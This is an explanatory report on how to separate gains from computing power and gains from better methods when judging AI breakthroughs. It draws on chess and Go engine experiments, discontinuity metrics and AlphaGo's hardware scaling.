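# Compute-adjusted and raw performance in judging AI breakthroughs

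## What it means to adjust an AI result for compute

Adjusting an AI result for compute means estimating how much of an improvement came from extra computing power and how much came from better methods. This is needed when a new system beats the previous record by a wide margin and its developers also used far more hardware than anyone had used before. Judging how much of the margin is a breakthrough requires estimating how well the older methods would have done on the larger machines, since nobody observed that result.

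Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as the multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the number of operations developers use to produce a system. Inference compute is the number the finished system uses for each move or answer. Developers can make a game-playing program stronger by training it for longer or by letting it search more positions before each move. An adjustment therefore has to specify which kind of compute it covers. If an analyst corrects only for training compute, a gain from longer searching will look like a gain from better methods.

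Compute seems to contribute heavily to the performance of current language models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the performance differences among the most advanced models to higher training compute. Methods still matter in its results, where differences between companies account for 14 to 18 per cent of the variation across language models.

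Much of the interest in this question comes from a debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability or impact. Takeoff could be fast without being discontinuous, and the essay *will ai undergo discontinuous progress* tries to put this distinction in practical terms. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA gives the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, successive language models from OpenAI, as examples of continuous progress, because each gain was unsurprising given the increase in scale and the better training techniques. That judgement already adjusts for compute. Someone who knew only the release dates and scores might have called the same steps discontinuous.

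### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what its past trend would predict. It measures a discontinuity's size by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, cares about such jumps because two much-discussed scenarios arguably require a large one: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and a single all-important deployment of an AI system.

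The arithmetic, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets it out, is short:

discontinuity = (improvement over the last record ÷ past improvement per year) − years since the last record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had averaged two units a year, and a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in one step scores zero. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

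Measuring a discontinuity requires several judgements, most importantly about where the past trend begins and whether it is linear or exponential. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) traces large, robust discontinuities to ten events across 38 trends, but these results don't give a base rate for technology in general because the group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

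The formula has no term for inputs. AI Impacts normally applies it to what this report calls the raw series, which plots the best performance achieved so far against calendar date, regardless of the resources used. A compute-adjusted series removes the effect of computing power or holds it constant, and the two series can lead to different conclusions about the same event. Nuclear weapons are an example from outside AI of how much such conclusions can differ. AI Impacts estimates that they represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. They did not clearly represent any progress in energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. AI Impacts wanted this kind of correction for AI too, and *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes its request for someone to measure the recent jump in computer Go "adjusted for hardware".

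Compute is only one of the inputs that could explain a record. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage argued for adjusting for data and human effort as well, and for tracking several states of the art at once, since a small team's best result on a small machine is a different record from a large team's best result on a huge one.

Games are convenient test cases because their players share a rating scale, Elo, on which a fixed difference in rating means a fixed expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated d Elo points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. A lead of 100 Elo points gives 64 per cent, and a lead of 200 gives about 75 per cent. *truth from zero* (2017) notes that these figures hold for every game.

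### Three calculations that share a name

People who speak of adjusting for compute may be doing any of three things.

One is to redraw the chart. The analyst replaces the calendar on the horizontal axis with the logarithm of compute, so that each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, and looks at where the new system falls. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for language models. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and found that it rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Their formula is

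C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is the gain in capability from a given multiplication of compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods.

Another way to adjust for compute is to compare systems at equal compute. In the formula, this means holding F fixed and measuring how much b has changed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* gives a small example. In 2008 the top rating on the Swedish computer chess list rose by four years' worth of progress more than the trend predicted. The testers had moved some programs to a faster computer at about the time that a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and both changes contributed to the jump. Two other rating lists that kept their old hardware also recorded a large jump. The average program on the Swedish list gained about 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the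 jumps on the other lists.

One can also hold performance fixed and measure the factor by which the compute needed to reach it has fallen. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Hernandez and Brown that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The same factor can be described as the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one.

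The slope k connects these quantities. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods alone add about 0.3 capability units a year at fixed compute. Dividing by their average slope of 0.168 and exponentiating gives a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability. However, the slope is hard to measure, and their range for that multiplier runs from 1 to 50. A modest and fairly stable gain in performance can correspond to very different reductions in compute when it is unclear how much extra compute improves performance.

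The slope k also depends on which models are used to estimate it. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to all of them counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. Ho and colleagues therefore measured k within families of models that share a training recipe, such as the different sizes of LLaMA, Meta's series of language models. They also excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the compute for their final training run doesn't include the compute used earlier on the larger model.

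### An invented example

Suppose the record in a game has been rising by 200 Elo points a year. The compute behind record-holding programs doubles every year, and experiments with existing methods show that each tenfold increase in compute adds 250 points. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so growing compute accounts for about 75 of the 200 points, and better methods must account for the other 125.

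Two years after the last record, a new program is 1,400 points stronger and uses 1,000 times the compute. The expected gain from the trend was 400 points, so the raw excess is 1,000 points, or five years of progress at the old rate.

Adjusting for compute means subtracting from the excess of 1,000 points only the gain from compute beyond what the trend already included. Two years of doubling would have brought a fourfold increase anyway, and the 150 points from that increase are already part of the 400 that the trend predicted. The actual increase was a thousandfold, or 250 times the expected one. That extra factor of 250 is worth about 600 points, which leaves an excess of about 400. Subtracting all 750 points for the thousandfold increase (three tenfold steps at 250 points each) would count the 150 points twice and leave only 250.

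The whole gain then breaks down as follows:

| Source of the gain | Elo points |
|---|---|
| Expected growth in compute over two years | 150 |
| Expected progress in methods over two years | 250 |
| Compute beyond the expected growth | 600 |
| Unexplained by the trend or by compute | 400 |
| Total | 1,400 |

Looking at methods alone gives the same result. The thousandfold increase in compute accounts for 750 of the 1,400 points gained, which leaves 650 for methods. Two years of ordinary progress in methods would have given 250, so the surplus is again 400. Subtracting the full effect of compute is legitimate here because the 250 points include no gain from compute.

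An adjusted gain of 400 points equals 2 years of progress at the whole trend's rate of 200 points a year, or 3.2 years at the rate of methods alone, 125 points a year. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 2-year figure is comparable with the raw figure of 5 years because both use the rate of the whole trend. The 3.2-year figure measures how far ahead of schedule the inventors were, and comparing it with the raw 5 years would mix two units.

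At equal compute, the same program beats the old method by 650 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 250 points, the old method would need about 400 times as much compute to catch up. Two years of ordinary progress in methods would have been equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

Plotting the record-holders against compute can mislead badly. In each past year, compute doubled and the record rose 200 points, so a line through the old record-holders climbs about 660 points per tenfold increase in compute. Extended to 1,000 times the compute, the line predicts a gain of nearly 2,000 points. The new program gained 1,400, about 600 fewer, so it looks like a disappointment even though its methods are more than three years ahead. A thousandfold increase in compute would have taken ten years at the old pace, so the line's prediction includes ten years of progress in methods when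 only two years have passed.

### Two ways for a jump to vanish

Commentators often say that a jump in performance "vanishes" after adjustment for compute. They can mean that the new system lies on the line drawn through the results of earlier methods. This is a strong claim if the line shows what those methods would have achieved with the new system's compute, allowing for ordinary progress in methods since then, because it leaves no unusual advance in methods to explain.

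The main weakness of the adjustment is usually how far the trend line must be extended beyond the old results. When a program uses 1,000 times the compute of its predecessors, nobody has run the old methods at that level, and their returns may have been about to fall. In the invented example, if the old methods would have gained only 100 points per tenfold increase beyond the expected fourfold, the extra compute explains about 240 points instead of 600. The unexplained part then grows to 760 points, or 3.8 years of the whole trend. Making use of compute that would have been wasted on older programs is also an advance in methods, and a straight line drawn through the old results hides it.

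Adjusting for compute sometimes means looking at the new method's own scaling curve, which shows how its performance changes as compute increases. If an experimenter runs the new system at many levels of compute and its performance rises smoothly, there may still have been a large breakthrough, because the whole curve may be new. Judging whether there was a jump requires measuring the distance between the new curve and the old one, which doesn't depend on how smooth either curve is.

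Gundlach and colleagues trained two kinds of language model at a range of small sizes: the LSTM, a design that was standard before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. Both models' error fell along a smooth power law as compute rose, but the Transformer's curve was steeper, so the gap between them widened. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that the factor was about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the researchers acknowledge that better tuning of the LSTMs might narrow the gap.

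Because the curves have different slopes, the compute-equivalent gain between them varies with compute. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The gain also varies in the invented example if the new method improves by 400 points per tenfold increase in compute and the old one by 250. At the new program's budget, the new method still leads the old one by 650 points. At the old budget, it loses 1,200 of its 1,400 points and leads by only 200. That is less than the 250 expected from two years of ordinary progress, so a comparison at the old budget would miss the invention altogether.

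A smooth curve can still be useful evidence that a developer who raised compute in small steps would have seen performance rise in small steps too. Whether developers will take small steps depends on their budgets, which the curve doesn't show.

### How the performance scale creates and removes jumps

All of these calculations measure performance on some scale, and the choice of scale can determine the result. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, computer scientist Ed Felten demonstrates this by exponentiating every Elo rating to create another rating system, which he calls ExpElo. It makes exactly the same predictions as Elo, but uses the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in ExpElo.

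The assumed shape of the trend has to match the scale. In the invented example, if ratings are exponentiated by raising ten to the power of the rating divided by 400, a record that rises 200 points a year grows about 3.2-fold a year. An analyst who recognises that trend as exponential will get the same five-year discontinuity as before, but one who draws a straight line through the last four years of exponentiated records will get more than 12,000 years.

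Felten thinks Elo is the natural choice for chess, partly because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and use evenly spaced Elo bands to class human players. A reader, Sami Liedes, objected that players can only be ranked by strength, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess, but replied that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

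Even with error rates, the measured size of an advance depends on the scale used. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images in a 2012 competition in which every other entrant mislabelled at least 25 per cent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at 3 years of progress using the raw error rate, 4 years using its logarithm and 6 years using its inverse. AI Impacts prefers the last two because it considers halving a 2 per cent error rate harder than getting from 50 per cent to 49. The competition had run for only two earlier years, which is too few to tell which scale makes the trend linear.

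Win rates distort more, because the same improvement can look huge or barely visible depending on the opponent. Against an opponent rated 700 points above the old record, the invented game's previous champion would score about 2 per cent and the new program about 98 per cent. Against an opponent rated 800 points below the old record, the previous champion would score 99 per cent and the new program slightly more than 99.99 per cent.

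Pass/fail scoring can make steady progress look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple case in which an underlying score rises with the logarithm of a model's scale, but the benchmark records only whether that score exceeds a threshold. The reported result stays at zero and then jumps to one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparently sudden abilities of language models come from metrics of this kind.

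Changing the metric does not remove every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, by replacing accuracy with two continuous measures. One was the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, and the other was the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of its predicted probabilities. On both measures, as on accuracy, performance began to improve only after the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. This is good evidence that scoring thresholds cannot fully explain the jumps. However, the finding is about how ability changes with loss, and how quickly models pass the turning point in calendar time depends on how fast developers reduce the loss.

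## Splitting progress in chess and Go between hardware and software

Every adjustment for compute depends on how well the older method would have done with the newer compute. In most of AI, researchers can only estimate this, because running an old method at modern scale costs too much or nobody has maintained the code. In chess, they can test it directly, because many old programs still run on modern computers. They can also limit a modern program to the number of positions an old computer could have searched, then measure the rating difference by playing the old and new programs against each other.

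Researchers have also used statistical comparisons of many historical programs to estimate how strength rose with compute. Their estimates of hardware's share of the progress are far higher than those from most of the direct tests.

### A line through six decades of programs

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimated how much extra compute has improved performance in five fields, including chess and Go. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people. Later ratings come from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play one another, because by then programs were too strong for human opponents. For Go, the researchers inferred a program's strength from the rank of its human opponents and the number of handicap stones, then converted ranks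 to Elo. The Go regression starts in 1990 because little information survives about the compute earlier programs used.

They fitted the same equation to both games:

Elo = a + k log₁₀ C

Here C is a program's compute, a is a constant, and k is the number of Elo points associated with a tenfold increase in compute.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the regression | 31 | 104 |
| Elo per tenfold increase in compute (k) | 242 | 246 |
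| Share of variance explained (R²) | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line, in Elo | 180 | 396 |
| Elo gained per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Yearly growth in compute, in powers of ten | 0.14 | 0.3 |

In both chess and Go, each tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of about 240 rating points, a lead that gives the stronger player an expected score of 80 per cent. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned its hardware around a similar figure of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed.

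### Two meanings of "share explained"

Compute explains 49 per cent of the variation in Go. This figure, R², measures how close individual programs are to the fitted line, not how much of the progress came from hardware. The typical distance from the line is 396 rating points, which equals the effect of a fortyfold change in compute and gives the stronger player an expected score of 91 per cent. Differences in strength between programs on similar machines lower R² even if hardware accounts for the whole upward trend.

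The share of progress due to compute is the yearly growth in compute multiplied by k, divided by the yearly gain in Elo. In Go, 0.3 × 246 gives about 74 of the 84 points, or 88 per cent. In chess, 0.14 × 242 gives about 34 of the 37.6 points, or 90 per cent. The chess share happens to be close to the chess R², but the two numbers measure different things.

The 88 per cent figure for Go is less reliable than it looks, because it combines progress of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s with a growth rate for compute since 1990 only. Thompson and colleagues also give two figures for that growth that don't quite match, a doubling every year and a rise of about a hundred billion times. A hundred-billion-fold rise over thirty years is about 0.37 powers of ten a year, compared with 0.30 for a yearly doubling. At 246 Elo points per power of ten, the higher rate would account for about 90 points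 a year, more than the 84 to be explained.

### Software that improved alongside the hardware

Both calculations treat k as the effect of compute alone. But a line through successive programs also reflects gains from better software, as in the invented game of the previous section.

Suppose that compute at fixed software adds k points per power of ten, that software adds m points a year, and that compute grows by g powers of ten a year. Each power of ten then takes 1/g years to arrive, and software improves by m/g points in the meantime. A line fitted through the record-holders has a slope of

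k + m/g

and the analyst sees only the sum. In the invented game, that sum was about 660 points. A regression on the old record-holders would have an R² of 100 per cent, although better methods supplied 125 of every 200 points.

With g at 0.14, the chess slope of 242 is consistent with software having contributed nothing. It is equally consistent with a tenfold increase in compute adding only 100 Elo and software adding 20 Elo a year, which would be more than half of the progress. The regression has no term for the date, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the unexplained 12 per cent of the variance in chess reflects, among other things, algorithmic improvement independent of compute. But the effect of software that improved in step with the hardware would be included in the 88 per cent that the regression does explain.

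In 2006 Go programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many simulated games from it. The method raised the level of play sharply. Programs using it could also turn extra compute into more simulations, which earlier Go programs could not do.

Thompson and colleagues give two reasons to think that more compute causes better performance. First, engineers in these fields test how performance changes as they vary the compute. The US weather service, for example, can let a one-hour forecast calculation run for two hours to see whether a faster computer would be worth buying. The researchers concede that this argument may fit chess since 1997 less well, because the computers in use have become cheaper and programmers may have had less need to justify extra compute. Second, organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers when they could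 have let falling prices reduce their spending, and they would be unlikely to do that if they doubted the benefit.

These are good reasons to believe that compute improves performance, but weaker reasons to accept the estimate of 242 points per tenfold increase, because that number still comes from the line. Deep Blue's planning figure of 200 is a partial check. If it held throughout, compute would account for 28 of the 37.6 points a year, or about three-quarters.

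*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* also regresses changes in Elo on changes in compute, which removes any steady trend from both. The Go slope falls only a little, to 209, but the chess slope drops to 93 with an R² of 0.03. The chess drop could mean that steadily improving software had raised the original slope. It could also be noise, since a year's growth in chess compute is worth about 34 Elo points on the original estimate and individual programs scatter around the line by 180. The paper says that its measure of compute implicitly includes the changes in algorithms that programmers needed to make use of it. On that reading, 90 per cent is the joint contribution of bigger computers and the software written to exploit them.

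### Moving programs between old and new machines

Direct tests vary either the hardware or the software and hold the other constant. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, play slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. Hippke slowed it by limiting the number of positions it could search, and used old benchmarks to match each limit to the processors of a given year. The purpose was to measure compute overhang, which is existing computing power that a better method could use immediately.

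Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 on 2019 hardware. It reached Kasparov's level of 2,850 on a 486 processor that went on sale in 1994, while Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to do the same in 1997. The gap between new and old software was slightly more than ten years at its widest, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. It was smaller on the even slower machines of the 386 era. With the software held fixed, the rating rose about 550 points over a roughly 1,500-fold increase in compute, or 175 points per tenfold increase, which is well below 242.

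However, adjusting for compute means estimating how old software would perform on new machines. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed testing both this and the reverse in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), and offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment. In one match, the old program would run on hardware from its own period, and the tester would find how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the other, the new program would run on modern hardware, and the tester would find how much compute the old program needs to keep up.

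Hippke ran a version of the second match with Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13. Rebel had a rating of 2,415 on a Pentium of its day. On a rented modern server, it could search nearly 200 times as many positions per move. It played 1,911 games, drew 18 and lost the rest. That result puts it about 941 points below Stockfish, at roughly 2,689. The extra compute closed 274 points of the 1,215-point gap, or 23 per cent.

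Those 274 points are about 120 per tenfold increase, half the slope in the regression, so extending the regression line to the new hardware would have overstated Rebel's gain by a factor of two. The games were fast, and a rating difference that depends on 18 draws is imprecise (Hippke gives a margin of 63 points), but neither problem is big enough to explain the twofold discrepancy.

Part of the explanation is that a fixed program gains less from each successive doubling of its search. In an experiment with another program, Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while going from about 2 million to 4 million added 79. A single slope for all of chess history averages over these diminishing gains. Each generation of programmers also rewrote its programs for the machines it had, so the historical record doesn't include programs running with far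 more compute than they were designed for.

In a second match covering a shorter period, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor from 2021 was about eight times as fast as one from 2013. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times its usual compute (range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13. With eight times the compute, the realistic hardware gain, it gained 189 points.

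Hardware's share depends on the size of the whole Elo gap, which differs between two rating lists. The Stockfish developers, who test each version against earlier ones, put the gap at 631 points. A list based on games between many different programs puts it at 379. Hardware therefore accounts for 30 per cent of the gap on the first list and 50 per cent on the second, for the same games. The split can also be measured in doublings of compute instead of Elo. The hardware supplied three doublings and the software was worth five, so hardware accounts for 37.5 per cent.

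The size of the hardware gain is open to dispute. Before running these matches, Hippke had guessed that 70 per cent of progress came from software and 30 per cent from hardware, assuming that compute grows about 400-fold in eight years. The processors in the later comparison differed by a factor of eight.

### What the Swedish rating list holds fixed

The rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) offers another check, but its hardware was standard only for limited periods. Although AI Impacts describes it as a test on "standard hardware", which suggests a compute-adjusted series, the machine running the year-end leader changed 14 times between 1984 and 2023. In the early years the leader was usually a dedicated chess computer with its own processor, and the machine changed almost every year. From 2001 the leaders ran on the same platform for years at a time: an Athlon until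 2007, a four-core Q6600 until 2016 and an eight-core 1800X until 2021.

Within each of those periods the hardware under the leader stayed the same, so gains in the record came from software:

| Platform | Years | Rating of year-end leader | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlon 1200 | 2001–2007 | 2,709 to 2,935 | 226 |
| Q6600 | 2008–2016 | 3,238 to 3,366 | 128 |
| 1800X | 2017–2021 | 3,406 to 3,578 | 172 |

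Together they account for 526 of the 869 points the record gained between 2001 and 2021. The other 343 came in the two years when the testers changed platform, including 303 in the 2008 jump described in the previous section.

The association has also rated some programs on two platforms at once, which isolates the effect of hardware. According to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022), moving from the Q6600 to the 1800X raised Pedone's rating by 47 points, Booot's by 73 and Marvin's by nearly 100. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) adds Arasan, which gained 85 points from the faster machine. On the slower one, it was 202 points ahead of an earlier version of itself. The four hardware gains average 76 points, but the individual figures are imprecise. On the association's last list, which Sandin (2023) posted as *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, a rating from 200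 games has a margin of about 50 points either way.

If the 2017 change of machine added about 76 points and the 2008 change about 120, which is what the average program on the list gained at the time, hardware accounts for roughly 200 of the 869 points, or 23 per cent. That is the same share as in the Rebel match. The agreement is partly luck, since the periods and machines differ, but it makes the Rebel result harder to dismiss as a quirk of one old program.

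Even this list cannot separate the two inputs completely. The Q6600 had four processor cores, but a program gains from them only if it is written to divide its search between them. According to a change log from SSDF (2019), every program on the Q6600 and the 1800X could use several processors. Hippke pointed out in the discussion of Christiano's proposal that almost no program before about 1996 could do so efficiently. At the end of 2022 the top place went to Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program that ran on a graphics card, a different type of processor from the ones earlier leaders used.

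### Reaching 1995 strength or 2015 strength

Christiano had expected complications like the extra cores. His proposal divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A match at the old level of play mainly measures better software. A match at the modern level also measures adaptation to bigger computers, because the old program has to use an amount of compute it was not designed for.

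He later illustrated how much this matters, using Hippke's measurements and the 1995 world computer championship, which Fritz won. A team with modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, while a team with modern hardware could have won it for far less than a thousandth of the money. Judged by the cost of reaching 1995 strength, software progress looks several times less important than hardware progress.

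The answer reverses if the target is 2015 strength. Software then looks much more important, because old programs barely improve with more compute and may never reach that level on any affordable machine. The history is the same in both cases, but old programs can also reach the first target, and new ones just need less compute to do it.

Hippke's later match gives a point in between. Stockfish 13 played about as well as Rebel 6 on modern hardware while using 800 times less compute. The factors of 50 and 800 come from different pairs of programs, so they don't form a proper curve, but the direction fits Christiano's account that the compute advantage of new software grows with the level of play. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew in the same way in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

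A toy model from a reply to Christiano shows how the split can drift with time even when neither input slows down. Suppose a program's Elo rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of its compute, compute grows exponentially, and software adds a constant amount each year. With all constants set to one, the logarithm of compute is simply the time t, and

Elo = log t + t

so Elo rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The first term is hardware and the second is software. Hardware contributes most of the progress before t = 1 and an ever smaller part afterwards, although computers keep improving at the same exponential rate. Hippke found a similar pattern in the measurements, where compute accounted for about half of the gain over ten years and about 22 per cent over 25.

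Chess may make both hardware and software look more effective than they would be in other fields. Christiano chose it for its long history and consistent ratings, but a reader objected that these criteria select for a subject in which progress came from many small tricks and no single great breakthrough.

### When a percentage means something

Hippke suggested reporting four ratings, covering both the old and new programs on both the old and new machines. An example of why all four matter is the version of the invented game where the new method gains 400 points per tenfold increase in compute and the old method gains 250. Ratings here are relative to the previous champion.

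| | Old compute | 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0 | 750 |
| New method | 200 | 1,400 |

An analyst who adds the hardware first credits it with 750 of the 1,400 points, or 54 per cent. One who adds the new method first credits the method with 200 points and hardware with the remaining 1,200, or 86 per cent. Both calculations are valid. They differ because 450 points appear only when the new method and the extra compute are combined, and each analyst assigns those points to the input added second. Averaging the two results gives hardware 70 per cent, but this splits the 450 points equally by convention.

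A single split in Elo is safe only if both programs gain the same number of points from the same extra compute. A split in doublings of compute has a looser condition, that the new software acts like a fixed multiplier on compute at every level of play. Stockfish between 2013 and 2021 comes close to meeting it. The old version needed 32 times the compute to match the new one, and when Hippke slowed the new version to the old one's level, the factor was about 27, though from only ten games. Three doublings from hardware and five from software is therefore a reasonable summary of those eight years. No such summary exists for 1995 to 2015, because the multiplier is about 50 at one end and may have no finite value at the other.

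A percentage can therefore describe a specific counterfactual, such as how much of the gap Rebel would have closed on a modern computer. It doesn't show how much progress there would have been if hardware had not improved since 1995, because programmers would then have spent those years writing for slow machines. Hippke's test of Stockfish 8 on a 486 gives only a lower limit on what they might have achieved, since Stockfish's developers were writing for modern processors.

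All of these matches also vary only inference compute. That is nearly all the compute that matters for Rebel or Stockfish 8, which people wrote and tuned largely by hand, and Christiano preferred Stockfish 8 for this reason. Neural-network programs also depend on a great deal of compute used in training before any game is played. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* wrote that KataGo, a Go program, plays at the level of a strong amateur on one processor core with a single simulated line of play per move, and that old Go programs could not match it even on large computing clusters. Measured by inference compute, nearly all of KataGo's advantage comes from software, but training that software would have been infeasible on the computers of twenty years earlier. AlphaGo combined a trained network with a large search, so it requires an adjustment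 for both training and inference compute.

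## AlphaGo with and without its extra compute

AlphaGo is often cited as a sudden jump in AI ability. In October 2015 the program, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. No program had previously beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a feat that had seemed at least a decade away. AlphaGo also ran on a cluster much larger than the machines other leading Go programs used.

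### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo tree search of the strongest earlier programs and added two neural networks. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move, so the search can concentrate on a few promising ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search depends less on playing simulated games to the end.

DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time, while the best result from other groups was 44 per cent. A copy of the network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind trained the value network on positions from 30 million self-play games. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many games played out by the improved policy network, and used 15,000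 times less computation.

During a game, each simulation follows moves that have scored well so far or that the policy network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one fast simulated game from that position, and λ is the weight on the simulated game, which DeepMind set to 0.5. After thousands of simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has examined most often.

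### Go programs from 2012 to early 2016

The best Go programs of 2012 played at about 4 or 5 dan on the amateur scale. By 2015, Crazy Stone and Zen had reached 6 dan on KGS, an online Go server, so the best programs had gained only one or two ranks in three years. One amateur rank is worth roughly 230 Elo points. In DeepMind's tournament of Go programs, the 2015 version of Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929 and Zen had 1,888.

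Progress then sped up as other developers adopted neural networks. Brundage describes two programs that were not in DeepMind's tournament. One was darkfmcts3, the strongest version of Facebook's darkforest, which gained two or three ranks within months and settled at 5 dan. The other was Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because of neural networks. Only one or two people at Facebook worked on darkforest, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20.

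Brundage also doubted the claim that AlphaGo had arrived a decade early. That claim rested on the opinions of a few experts, and others had disagreed. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years. His prediction was about one year too early.

### Brundage's hardware argument

Brundage published his analysis in March 2016, the day before AlphaGo began its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. His main evidence was DeepMind's own test of how AlphaGo's strength varied with hardware:

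| GPUs | CPUs | Elo | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 | 47 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 | 142 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 61 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 28 |

The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui used 176 GPUs (graphics processors, which suit neural networks) and 1,202 CPUs. Brundage and others quote 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, but those figures are for the largest configuration DeepMind tested.

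With one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen19X. Additional hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between amateur and professional play. Brundage found no other current Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than its rivals on equivalent hardware, but by much less than the published comparison suggested.

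Constantin extended this argument in 2017. She concluded from the same measurements that exponential growth in hardware produces roughly linear growth in Elo, and that deep learning had not yet clearly beaten the existing trend in chess or Go.

### The version with one GPU

With one GPU, AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 252 points, which is more than one amateur rank and gives an expected score of 81 per cent. The comparison is approximate because AlphaGo had two seconds a move in the hardware test, while Crazy Stone had five in the tournament.

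The one-GPU version is also a poor guide to what AlphaGo's methods could do on modest hardware. Adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, more than the next 278 GPUs and 1,872 CPUs did combined, and put AlphaGo 809 points ahead of Crazy Stone. With one GPU, 40 parallel search threads probably had to wait for a single chip to run both networks. AlphaGo was equally weak, with a rating of 2,203, when DeepMind kept all eight GPUs but allowed only one search thread. The bottom of Brundage's range therefore describes a badly balanced system, and a version designed for one GPU would probably have done better.

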